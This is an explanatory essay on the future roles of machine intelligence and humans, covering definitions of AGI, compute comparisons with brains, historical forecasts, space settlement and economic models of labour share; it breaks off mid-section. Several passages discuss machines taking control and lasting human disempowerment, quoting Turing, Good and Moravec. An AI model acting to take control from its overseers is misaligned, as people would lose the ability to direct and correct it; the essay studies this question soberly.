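# The Roles of Machine Intelligence and Humans in a Future Civilisation, and What Fiction with Little AI Assumes

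## What counts as a large role for machines

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of artificial systems to do work that takes thought when people do it. This ability can be limited to one narrow field, as in a chess program, or extend across many, as in the models that now write software and prove theorems. Since the nineteenth century, a few writers have argued that machines will end up doing most of a civilisation's thinking, and perhaps running it. In much science fiction, however, people cross the galaxy, fight its wars and govern its planets, and computers are just tools they use. This contrast raises the questions of how large a part machine intelligence will play beside humans over the coming centuries, and whether stories set in human-run futures with little AI give a false picture of what is likely.

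Neither question has an answer until "a large part" means something definite, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

### AGI and compute

Much of the argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Researchers also use the term in narrower senses. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording seems to leave out physical tasks such as moving around, which is a large omission when the subject is who does a civilisation's work.

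In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. A machine with full marks counts as AGI. Two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly set out to measure mental ability, not economic effects, so a machine could get full marks and still cost more to run than a person doing the same job. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Replacement AI is the more important standard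 over centuries, because a capable machine changes rather little if it costs more than the people it could replace.

Some theorists doubt that human ability is a meaningful standard for measuring machines. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. These are good objections to using AGI as a term in a formal theory. They matter less for a question about roles, because an observer needs no theory of intelligence to check whether farms, hospitals and ministries can run without people.

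Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, in operations per second. It is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip. The *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists the chip's specification as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. These operations use numbers with only 256 possible values, which is imprecise but good enough for much of what AI models need. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

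### Five measures

A role can be large in at least five ways.

The most obvious measure is the share of thinking that machines do. It is better to count this in useful work, for which raw computation is a rough stand-in. The human share of computation is the calculation done by human brains as a fraction of all calculation done by brains and machines. Working it out requires a figure for the brain, and the available figures are guesses. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, scaled up from the circuitry of the retina and arrived at ten trillion operations a second for a whole brain. By that estimate, one H100 chip equals about 200 people, which may be roughly right for summarising documents but is absurd for bringing up a child.

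Income is another measure of how large a role machines play. Machines draw no wages, and whatever they earn goes to their owners, so the relevant figure is the labour share, the fraction of total income paid to people for their work. This share can fall a long way without anyone going hungry if the people who lose wages own some of the machines, but the same fall could leave them hungry if they own none.

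Decisions are harder to count because a machine can make them without having control. Control is the power to set a civilisation's goals and to reverse its decisions. A program that approves loans may make thousands of decisions a day, but the bank has control as long as its managers can overrule the program and change its purpose. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of control by humans, even if they remain alive and well off.

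Machines' share of the population of minds matters only if some machines are digital minds, computer systems capable of subjective experience. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether anyone should dismantle a very intelligent one when it became obsolete. Nobody has settled whether machines can have subjective experience. Even if they can, counting digital minds would be difficult, because ten thousand copies of one program might be ten thousand minds or one.

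The last way machines can have a large role is through physical presence, meaning how much matter, energy and territory they take up. Machines already make up nearly all of civilisation's presence beyond the Earth. No person has travelled beyond the vicinity of the Moon, while uncrewed probes have flown past every planet. Most of those probes have less computing power than a telephone, so machines can have a large physical presence without much intelligence.

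Arithmetic shows how much these measures can differ. Machines now do all but a tiny fraction of the world's arithmetic, though "computer" used to be a job title. According to Moravec, the machines built after the Second World War could do the arithmetical work of thousands of mathematicians, and the gap has since grown much wider. If every person alive did one sum a second, a single H100 chip would still be about 240,000 times faster than all of them combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

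The same machines score low or zero on the other four measures. They do nearly all of the world's arithmetic, but arithmetic has become so cheap that this brings in nowhere near all of the world's income. Hardly anyone believes that a pocket calculator has experiences. The machines' physical presence is modest. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about enough for 1.5 million American homes. The machines have no control, because people decide what they calculate and why. People also own the chips, through rather few companies, so any problem of control is among humans. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

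A sceptic can fairly answer that arithmetic was always subordinate work and never included choosing goals, whereas an AI able to do all the work people do could also do the work of managers and ministers. So the example proves that the measures can differ, but not that they will continue to.

### Four claims that people run together

Warnings and promises about AI tend to slide between four statements:

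1. Machines do most of the work.
2. Machines decide.
3. Humans are worse off.
4. Humans are gone.

One item on the list need not lead to the next. Machines could do most of the work under human orders, which is what the people who build them usually hope for. Humans could be worse off with no machine in charge of anything, if a few owners took the income and everyone else lost their wages. Machines could make the decisions and treat people well. Humans could also go extinct without powerful AI, and Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

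These claims also rest on different evidence. Whether machines will do most of the work depends mainly on what they can do and how much they cost. Whether they will make the decisions depends also on law, politics and how the machines behave, and whether people would be worse off depends on what one thinks a good life needs. Strong evidence for the first claim is therefore only weak evidence for the others, and thinking extinction far-fetched is no reason to expect that people will still do most of the work.

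### Early statements

The first writers on the subject combined these claims in quite different ways. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, treated watches and steam engines as evolving species in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, counts at least three authors who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines in the two decades after 1860. Butler thought it only a matter of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world". People would then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably better off for it, because the machines would need them for repairs and breeding. He admitted that people would lose this protection if machines came to reproduce by themselves, which he thought might happen one day. The letter ends with a call to destroy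 every machine at once, and it is unclear how much of it he meant.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was more earnest. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, so at some stage people should expect them "to take control". In another warning that year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if people kept machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would "feel greatly humbled".

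Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "singularity" later quoted the passage. Good also estimated the machine's value to the world at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant.

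Moravec (1988) gave machines the largest role and was the least troubled by it. *Mind Children* describes a "postbiological" world, in which the main thinkers are machines rather than living organisms. In a passage from organism.earth's collection of Moravec quotations, the human race has lost its place, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not consider this oblivion, because human culture would continue without the genes that built it.

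### Why centuries differ from years

These writers have been poor at predicting dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Moravec's 1993 timetable put reptile-class general-purpose robots in factories and some households between 2000 and 2010, which did not happen, and human-class ones between 2030 and 2040. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he guessed that his time scale was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". Turing gave a much wider range. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as saying that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

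The date AGI arrives matters far more to a forecast for the next ten years than to one for the next five hundred. If AGI arrives in either 2035 or 2085, a civilisation in 2500 will have lived with it for more than 400 years, and the 50-year difference would probably change little. The one exception is that the date may determine who builds AGI first and under what rules, and those arrangements might last.

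Whether AGI arrives at all matters far more than when it arrives. An event that could happen in any year and cannot be undone becomes more likely to have happened as time passes. If its chance of happening each year is *p*, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one per cent a year, that comes to 63% after one century and 95% after three. The formula is simplified, because it assumes the same chance every year. If some part of human work is beyond any machine, or if every society bans AGI and keeps the ban, then *p* is zero and stays zero. But someone who expects little AI in the year 2400 needs a reason that will still hold then, and slow progress is not enough. The same calculation applies to a lasting loss of control, so fifty good years under human direction would be less reassuring than they sound.

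What happens after AGI also matters, and AI is unlikely to stop at human level. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. I. J. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that if anyone could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. People could also change over the centuries. Moravec wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view". If the people of 2400 have computers in their heads, the human share of thinking will depend partly on who counts as human.

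Present growth rates are little help in forecasting as far ahead as 2400. A stock of compute that tripled every year would be about 3.5 billion times larger after twenty years, but growth would run short of chips, power or money long before then. It is more useful to know the upper limits of machines and brains.

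## Physical and evolutionary arguments for a machine majority

The case for a machine majority starts with materials. Evolution built brains out of cells, which are slow, hard to copy and unable to survive outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure. Engineers can build machines out of whatever works best. If machines can do the kinds of thinking that brains do, and if the universe has far more room for machines than for people, then most thinking will eventually happen in machines, even if people keep doing all the thinking they do now. This conclusion is only about the amount of thinking, not about control or human welfare.

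### Where machines have the advantage

Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. At that speed, a nerve signal takes roughly a millisecond to cross a brain. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as Ireland could send signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. Neurons also rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip goes through a couple of billion cycles a second. Brains make up for much of this difference by having billions of neurons work at once, but machines can work in parallel too.

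Ease of copying may matter more than speed. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and most of what they know is lost when they die. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can have a thousand copies working within hours. The population of digital workers could double as soon as the number of chips doubled. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) expects easy copying to change the meaning of words such as "adulthood" and "parenthood".

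A skull limits how much a brain can hold, whereas a machine's owner can keep adding storage. Engineers can also improve how a model learns and pass the improvement to every copy. Natural selection cannot do this for brains, because children do not inherit what their parents learned. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), Ćirković and Bradbury call evolution by design "quasi-Lamarckian", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that animals passed on traits they had acquired during their lives.

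Machines need no air, and they can tolerate far more radiation than people. The processor in NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars can take a dose of at least 2,000 grays, while five would kill most people. This tolerance involves a trade-off in speed, since the processor's design dates from the 1990s and it runs about ten times slower than an ordinary laptop chip. Anyone running a modern AI model in deep space would need heavy shielding or better error correction, or would have to accept slow computation.

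Physics also leaves plenty of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23) and *T* is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, uses about 4 × 10^−13 joules for each 8-bit operation, calculated from the computing power and electricity figures in Epoch AI's *Data centers*. That is about 150 million times the minimum for a single bit. One such operation may erase several hundred bits, so the possible improvement is smaller, but it is still several hundred thousandfold. Engineers may never get close to this limit.

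### Dick's Intelligence Principle

These advantages matter only if somebody develops them. In 2003 the historian of science Steven Dick gave a reason to think somebody always will. Under his Intelligence Principle, which Ćirković and Bradbury quote and adopt, maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

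Dick's argument was about alien civilisations. Ćirković and Bradbury cite estimates that Earth-like planets began forming more than nine billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than the Earth's. If technological civilisations arise at all, most are probably much older than ours. Dick reasoned that cultural evolution could have taken them beyond biology, into a "postbiological universe" where "machines are the predominant intelligence". He wrote that this "may" have happened, although the principle would suggest a stronger claim.

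The principle does not mention machines, so a machine majority does not follow from it alone. People have improved their collective intelligence with writing, schools and iodised salt, and they could go on to drugs or gene editing. Machines would become the majority only if building them takes the fewest resources of any way to keep improving intelligence after these other methods reach their limits. The physical advantages of machines make this plausible.

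A bigger difficulty is that there is little evidence for calling it a principle. Dick had only one technological species as an example, and much of what fits the pattern comes from its last few centuries. Evolution in general shows no steady trend towards intelligence. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, and most lineages have done well without anything like it. Human cultures have also abandoned difficult technology, as fifteenth-century China did when it stopped building its great ocean-going fleets. The phrase "to the extent" also makes the principle hard to refute, because one can always say that a civilisation that stopped improving had improved as far as it could.

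A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. Suppose most societies would be content not to develop machine intelligence, but a few develop it and gain an advantage in trade or war. The others then have to copy them or fall behind. This version assumes only long-lasting rivalry and the lack of an authority strong enough to stop everyone, so it doesn't require a universal love of knowledge. Whether those two conditions will last for centuries depends on politics rather than on any law of nature.

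Ćirković and Bradbury extend this idea to the history of life, suggesting that AI could begin a seventh great stage. The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach had identified six, ending with intelligence and technology. In the earlier stages, new forms of life mostly did not eliminate the old ones. Bacteria still weigh about 35 times as much as all animals combined. Humans do nearly all of the planet's abstract thinking but make up only about a ten-thousandth of its living matter. Machines could likewise take over most of the thinking and leave a great many people alive, but they could also wipe people out, as humans did with the large mammals they hunted to extinction.

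### The human share of computation

Comparing the total computing power of human brains with that of AI chips can show how far along this process is. Common estimates for one brain run from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, well above Moravec's retina-based figure of 10^13. For about eight billion people, the common estimates give a total of 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^27 operations a second.

Installed AI compute is growing so fast that published figures soon become outdated. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who argues that labour's share of income will fall towards zero after AGI, put it at 10^21 operations a second. That is about half a million H100 chips, fewer than a third of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16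 million were running. All 20 million together would perform 4 × 10^22 operations a second.

No firm total exists for the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, but it can be estimated by extrapolation. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million H100s, or 10^23 operations a second. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, provides a rough check, reporting that the largest sites hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s and 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would imply a total of 44 million in July. The 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the two estimates agree less closely than they appear to.

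The human share is then *H* / (*H* + *M*), where *H* stands for brains and *M* for machines, and parity occurs when *H* equals *M*. At 10^15 operations per brain, *H* is 80 times *M*, so the machine stock must double 6.3 times to reach parity. At 10^18 operations per brain, *H* is 80,000 times *M*, and parity takes 16.3 doublings.

The date of parity depends on how long each doubling takes, and the table gives three possibilities. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If that continues, the total stock will eventually double at the same rate. Performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, so the stock would double at roughly that rate if spending stopped growing but chips kept improving. The third possibility, a doubling every ten years, represents a severe slowdown.

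| Operations a second per brain | Human share, end of 2026 | Doublings to parity | Parity if compute doubles every 9 months | Every 1.7 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec) | 44% | None | Already past | Already past | Already past |
| 10^15 | 98.8% | 6.3 | 2031 | 2037 | 2090 |
| 10^18 | 99.999% | 16.3 | 2039 | 2054 | 2190 |

Depending on the estimate used for the brain's computing power, people now do either less than half of all calculation or practically all of it. A thousandfold difference between estimates equals ten doublings of machine computation, which would take seven and a half years at the present pace and a century at the slowest pace in the table. The choice of estimate therefore matters a great deal for planning for 2035 but hardly at all for predictions about 2400, provided that growth continues in some form.

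Errors in the chip count matter even less. The ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two, which is one doubling. The count leaves out phones, laptops and chips from smaller designers, which lowers the total, but it also uses manufacturers' specified peak speeds, which chips usually don't reach in practice.

If long-run compute reached a speculative ceiling of 10^54 operations a second, eight billion human brains would have a share between 10^−29 and 10^−26. Reaching that ceiling would take the entire output of about seven million Suns if each operation erased one bit at room temperature. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get around this energy requirement, but nobody has built one that comes close. The output of our Sun alone would allow about 10^47 bit erasures a second, which would still leave people with less than a billionth of a billionth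 of all computation. A population of a trillion, which Ćirković mentions and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave as one mark of a "posthuman" society, would delay parity by only seven doublings of machine computing capacity.

### Power, chips and ability

The table assumes that somebody can make and power the chips. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use about 160 gigawatts. AI worldwide draws "tens of gigawatts", according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 20 times as many operations per joule as Colossus 2. At 10^18, it does about 20,000 times as many. At Moravec's estimate of 10^13, Colossus 2 does nearly five times as many operations per joule as the brain.

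At Colossus 2's efficiency, parity at 10^15 would take 3.4 terawatts, about as much electricity as the world generates. Parity at 10^18 would take a thousand times more, roughly 2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nobody will build that with present chips, so the earlier dates in the table require large gains in efficiency as well as more factories and power stations.

The 20-watt figure overstates the brain's efficiency, though. A brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and people usually also want housing, transport and hot meals. World energy use of all kinds averages around 2,400 watts a person. An employer choosing between a worker and a machine compares the cost of the whole person with that of the whole machine, which makes the brain's advantage much smaller.

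Chips are getting harder to improve. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, thought that the steady doubling of transistors per chip had probably reached its limit, since engineers cannot insulate parts only a few nanometres across. They expected quantum computers to take over. But quantum computers have known advantages only for particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, and nobody has shown that they would speed up thinking in general. Ordinary chips have kept improving by other means. By Epoch AI's count, performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over new spending.

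Money will limit the growth of computing power before physics does. New compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI finds hints of further slowing that are not statistically significant. Much of the growth comes from bigger budgets. Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest buyers have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. If all spending grew at that rate, it would exceed world output in roughly nine years. The nine-month doubling therefore has to end within a decade or so unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, so the slower columns of the table are better guides to the long run.

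Even unlimited chips would not guarantee ability. Gale and colleagues list 207 billion neurons for the African elephant and 86 billion for people. A honeybee has about a million, yet it can fly, navigate, build and tell other bees where the flowers are. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, so the arrangement of neurons clearly matters a great deal. Machines likewise depend on how their computation is organised, and a warehouse of chips running bad software would achieve little.

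Software and chip design can also make machines more useful without adding raw operations. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Parity in operations could therefore come well before or well after parity in useful thinking. Still, the comparison shows that hardware is unlikely to confine machines to a minor role for centuries. If they do stay in a minor role that long, the obstacle is more likely to be software, economics or politics.

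### Emulated and enhanced people

In all these sums, a mind is either human or a machine. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world full of minds that are arguably both. An "em", or emulation, begins as a scan of one person's brain, detailed enough to record its cells and connections. Programmers add a model of how each type of cell handles signals, then run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models are good enough, the em remembers the person's childhood and can do the person's job.

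Hanson then uses ordinary economics to predict that employers would make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred very productive people, and that competition would push wages down to about the cost of running an em. A typical em would think around a thousand times faster than its original did. Biological humans would live in retirement on their investments, if they had any. Almost all the thinking in Hanson's world runs on artificial hardware, but nearly all of it is done by minds with human personalities and memories. If ems are conscious, they are also digital minds, whose future numbers some experts have tried to estimate.

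Emulation is a long way behind ordinary AI. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show how each cell behaves. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating one human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second if a simple model of firing neurons is enough. That would require 500 H100s. If the model must follow electrical activity inside each cell, their estimate rises to 10^22, and a single emulation would need a quarter of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. So companies will probably have cheaper machines for most jobs before anyone can run an emulation. Over several centuries the delay might not matter, and some people would want emulation as a way of not dying.

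Enhancing humans also blurs the line between human and machine. Surgeons already implant electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. Later implants might connect a healthy brain to outside computers, which would avoid putting hot chips inside the skull. If a brain that does 10^15 operations a second were linked to a thousand H100s, it would do about a two-thousandth of the calculation, yet the person might sincerely describe all of it as their own thinking.

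Ćirković and Bradbury say it makes no difference to their argument whether advanced civilisations are best described as "being computers" or "having computers". This is right for their argument, which concerns where such civilisations might live, but the distinction could matter greatly to people. Someone who has computers can, at least in principle, tell them what to do. Connecting a human brain to computers does not put the human in control if the computers choose the goals and the brain goes along with them.

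### Why distance favours machines

The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that uses a noticeable fraction of the Sun's output therefore has to work mostly beyond Earth, in places where people cannot live without elaborate protection. Even if everyone on Earth did without AI, machines elsewhere could come to do most of the civilisation's thinking.

Gale and colleagues suggest that space may suit computers like ours better than the surface of a habitable planet, because it is dry and cold and does not corrode them. Ćirković and Bradbury add that cold makes computing more efficient. The minimum heat for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 10 degrees above absolute zero could in theory do about 30 times as much computation with the same energy as one at room temperature. They conclude that advanced civilisations would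 tend to move towards the outer Galaxy, where weaker starlight makes it colder, until matter became too scarce. This conclusion is weak for a civilisation anywhere near our level, because present chips use so much more energy than the theoretical minimum that better engineering would gain far more than moving somewhere colder.

Travel between the stars would be harder on human bodies than travel within the solar system. Voyager 1, one of the fastest probes ever launched, would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. At a tenth of the speed of light, far beyond any present spacecraft, the trip would take more than 40 years. A crew would need food, air and shielding, and would probably need to have children along the way. A machine could switch itself off for the journey, and an em could travel as a radio signal if there were a receiver at the other end. People might still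 go, in large ships or as frozen embryos that machines would raise, but machines would almost certainly get there first and do most of the preparation.

Distance also makes remote control impractical. An engineer on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply from the nearest star, so the machines there would have to make their own decisions or do very little. In this one setting, it follows quite directly from the argument that machines will do the work that they will also make the decisions. The builders could choose the machines' goals before launch but could not easily change them afterwards.

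### The missing alien machines

If machines are so well suited to space, it is odd that astronomers have never seen alien ones. A probe that built copies of itself from asteroids and travelled at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that the absence of such probes means there are no other technological civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the wider puzzle of why a universe with so many old planets shows no sign of anyone else.

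Ćirković thinks arguments like Tipler's tacitly assume that advanced minds will spread as organisms do. Organisms fill every available niche because natural selection favours those that leave more offspring, but minds that no longer reproduce through genes may have no urge to expand. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads without limit, with a "city-state", which stays compact and perfects what it has, partly because spreading out slows communication between its parts. A city-state need not run out of energy soon. Fusion in stars releases less than 1% of their mass as usable energy, and a civilisation could get at least ten times more from the gravity of a dead star.

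A good reply to this is that natural selection does not work only on genes. If a thousand machine civilisations stay at home and one keeps sending out copies of itself, almost everything an astronomer could see would eventually belong to that one. Ćirković's argument therefore explains the silence only if practically every machine civilisation stays compact, or if the compact ones stop the others from spreading.

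Gale and colleagues propose that machine civilisations communicate by quantum entanglement, which our instruments would miss. This does not work as described, because entanglement cannot carry a message without an ordinary signal as well. The weaker claim that we could miss such civilisations is reasonable, since efficient machines might use narrow beams and waste little heat, and astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky in any detail.

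The silence counts against the combined claim that technological civilisations are common, that they usually turn into machines, and that the machines usually spread in ways we could notice. We can infer little from it about whether machines come to do most of the thinking within a civilisation, since we would not see a machine majority that stayed around one star. It is also poor evidence that AI tends to destroy its makers, because machines that had replaced their makers would still be around and would be at least as able to cross the Galaxy.

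## Economic models of human and machine work

Even if machines become cheap and capable, people could still receive most of the income, as long as they keep the jobs on which everything else depends. In one recent economic model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. In another, it can fall to zero, settle near its present level or rise towards 100%, depending on what happens to the last few tasks that only people can do. Both models cover growth and income but not who gives the orders.

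### If compute can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI arrives and that the world's compute grows without limit. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That amount can be enormous, so replacing every worker becomes possible but not necessarily worthwhile. The definition includes physical work, since computers can run machinery, and in that case "compute" means a bundle of computation and energy. Compute can't physically grow without limit, but his results only require it to become very large.

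Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. For the economy to grow for ever, either the amount of bottleneck work must also grow for ever or its price must rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, science and defence. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of courts, though courts are a doubtful example because a larger economy gives people more to litigate over.

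In a toy economy of 100 people, each unit of output takes one unit of farming and one unit of nursing. A person can do one unit of either job. A machine needs one unit of compute to do a unit of farming and four to do a unit of nursing. Before machines arrive, 50 people farm and 50 nurse, so the economy produces 50 units and each person earns half a unit of output.

Machines start with farming, where they need the least compute. Once there are 100 units of compute, machines do all the farming, all 100 people nurse, and output is 100. More farming machines would now be pointless, because there is nobody to do more nursing. Any further compute therefore has to go into both jobs, and each extra unit of output takes five units of it, one for farming and four for nursing. A human nurse saves the economy four units of compute, so 100 nurses count as 400, and output is

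*Y* = (*Q* + 400) / 5

where *Q* is the amount of compute.

Output is now the sum of what compute and labour each produce. When machines could only farm, extra chips were useless without extra nurses, but chips that can do both jobs raise output without extra workers. A nurse earns 0.8 units, the value of the compute that would otherwise do the same work. Pay cannot go higher, because employers would buy compute instead. It does not fall to zero, because compute used for nursing is not available for anything else. Total wages therefore stay at 80 units while output keeps growing. With 600 units of compute, output is 200 and labour gets 40% of it. With 99,600 units, output is 20,000 and labour gets 0.4%. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by 80 units in either case, which hardly anyone would notice in the richer economy. Restrepo's title refers to how little human work would be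 missed.

He proves the same result for any number of jobs and skills, as long as doubling all inputs doubles output. The general form is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *E*) + *N*

where *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. *E* is the compute it would take to replace the people who work alongside machines in the same jobs. *N* is the contribution of people whose best use is supplementary work that machines leave alone. *N* has a ceiling too, because machines would take over any such work that became expensive enough. Labour income is therefore limited and output is not, so the labour share tends to zero. In this economy it can never exceed the human share of computation.

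Restrepo claims that much of today's work "may never be automated" because compute has more important uses. Fortune (2026) reported a stronger version, that most human work won't be automated. Either way, such work stays with people because they do it so cheaply, so keeping the job does not bring a rising wage.

In Restrepo's model, compute can also do research. Output then grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 10% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 15% a year. This growth would be very fast but not explosive, and it would continue even if the human population shrank.

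### Comparative advantage and wages

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each makes more of the goods where its advantage is largest or its disadvantage smallest. By the same reasoning, people should always have something to sell to advanced AI, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called "a country of geniuses in a data center".

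People have something to sell in the toy economy, where everyone has a nursing job. But comparative advantage does not guarantee them a growing income or a steady share of total income. It would protect the labour share only if machines did only farming and people did all the nursing, and output would then stay at 100 however much compute there was. Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's example only one of the two countries has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. People are then like the small country, selling their work at the price for which machines could do it.

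Restrepo does show that total wages would be no lower than before machines. If they were lower, some of the workers could move to a "no-AGI zone", produce things in the old way and add more to output than they had in the AGI economy. Total output would then rise, which is impossible if competitive markets were already producing as much as they could. In the toy economy, pay rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

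This result concerns all wages together, so particular workers can still lose badly. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) observe in *Discussion* that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The toy economy shows why they might not. Suppose compute has passed 100 units but nobody yet knows how to make a machine nurse. Nurses are the only thing in short supply, so each earns a full unit. When nursing machines arrive, pay drops to 0.8. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if automation has been waiting for better algorithms, and gradual changes if it has been waiting for more compute.

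If machines never learned to nurse, output would stay at 100, farming machines would be so plentiful that their work was worth nothing, and nurses would receive all the income.

### If every task is essential

That ending is one of the possible outcomes in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat every task as a weak link, meaning that production cannot do without it and its scarcity limits output however plentiful everything else is. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which one faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986. In its simplest form, their production function is

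*Y* = (Σ *Y*_*i*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)), with σ < 1

where *Y*_*i* is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero in the toy economy, where no amount of farming replaces nursing. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task that machines do in infinite quantity adds nothing to the sum, and the remaining tasks set the limit. With two tasks at 100 units each and σ at 0.5, output is 50. Making one task infinite only raises output to 100.

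Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily machines replace workers across the economy, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. The price of computing also fits a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, because computing power became so cheap. This is good evidence about computers that needed people to operate them, but it may not apply to machines that do whole jobs.

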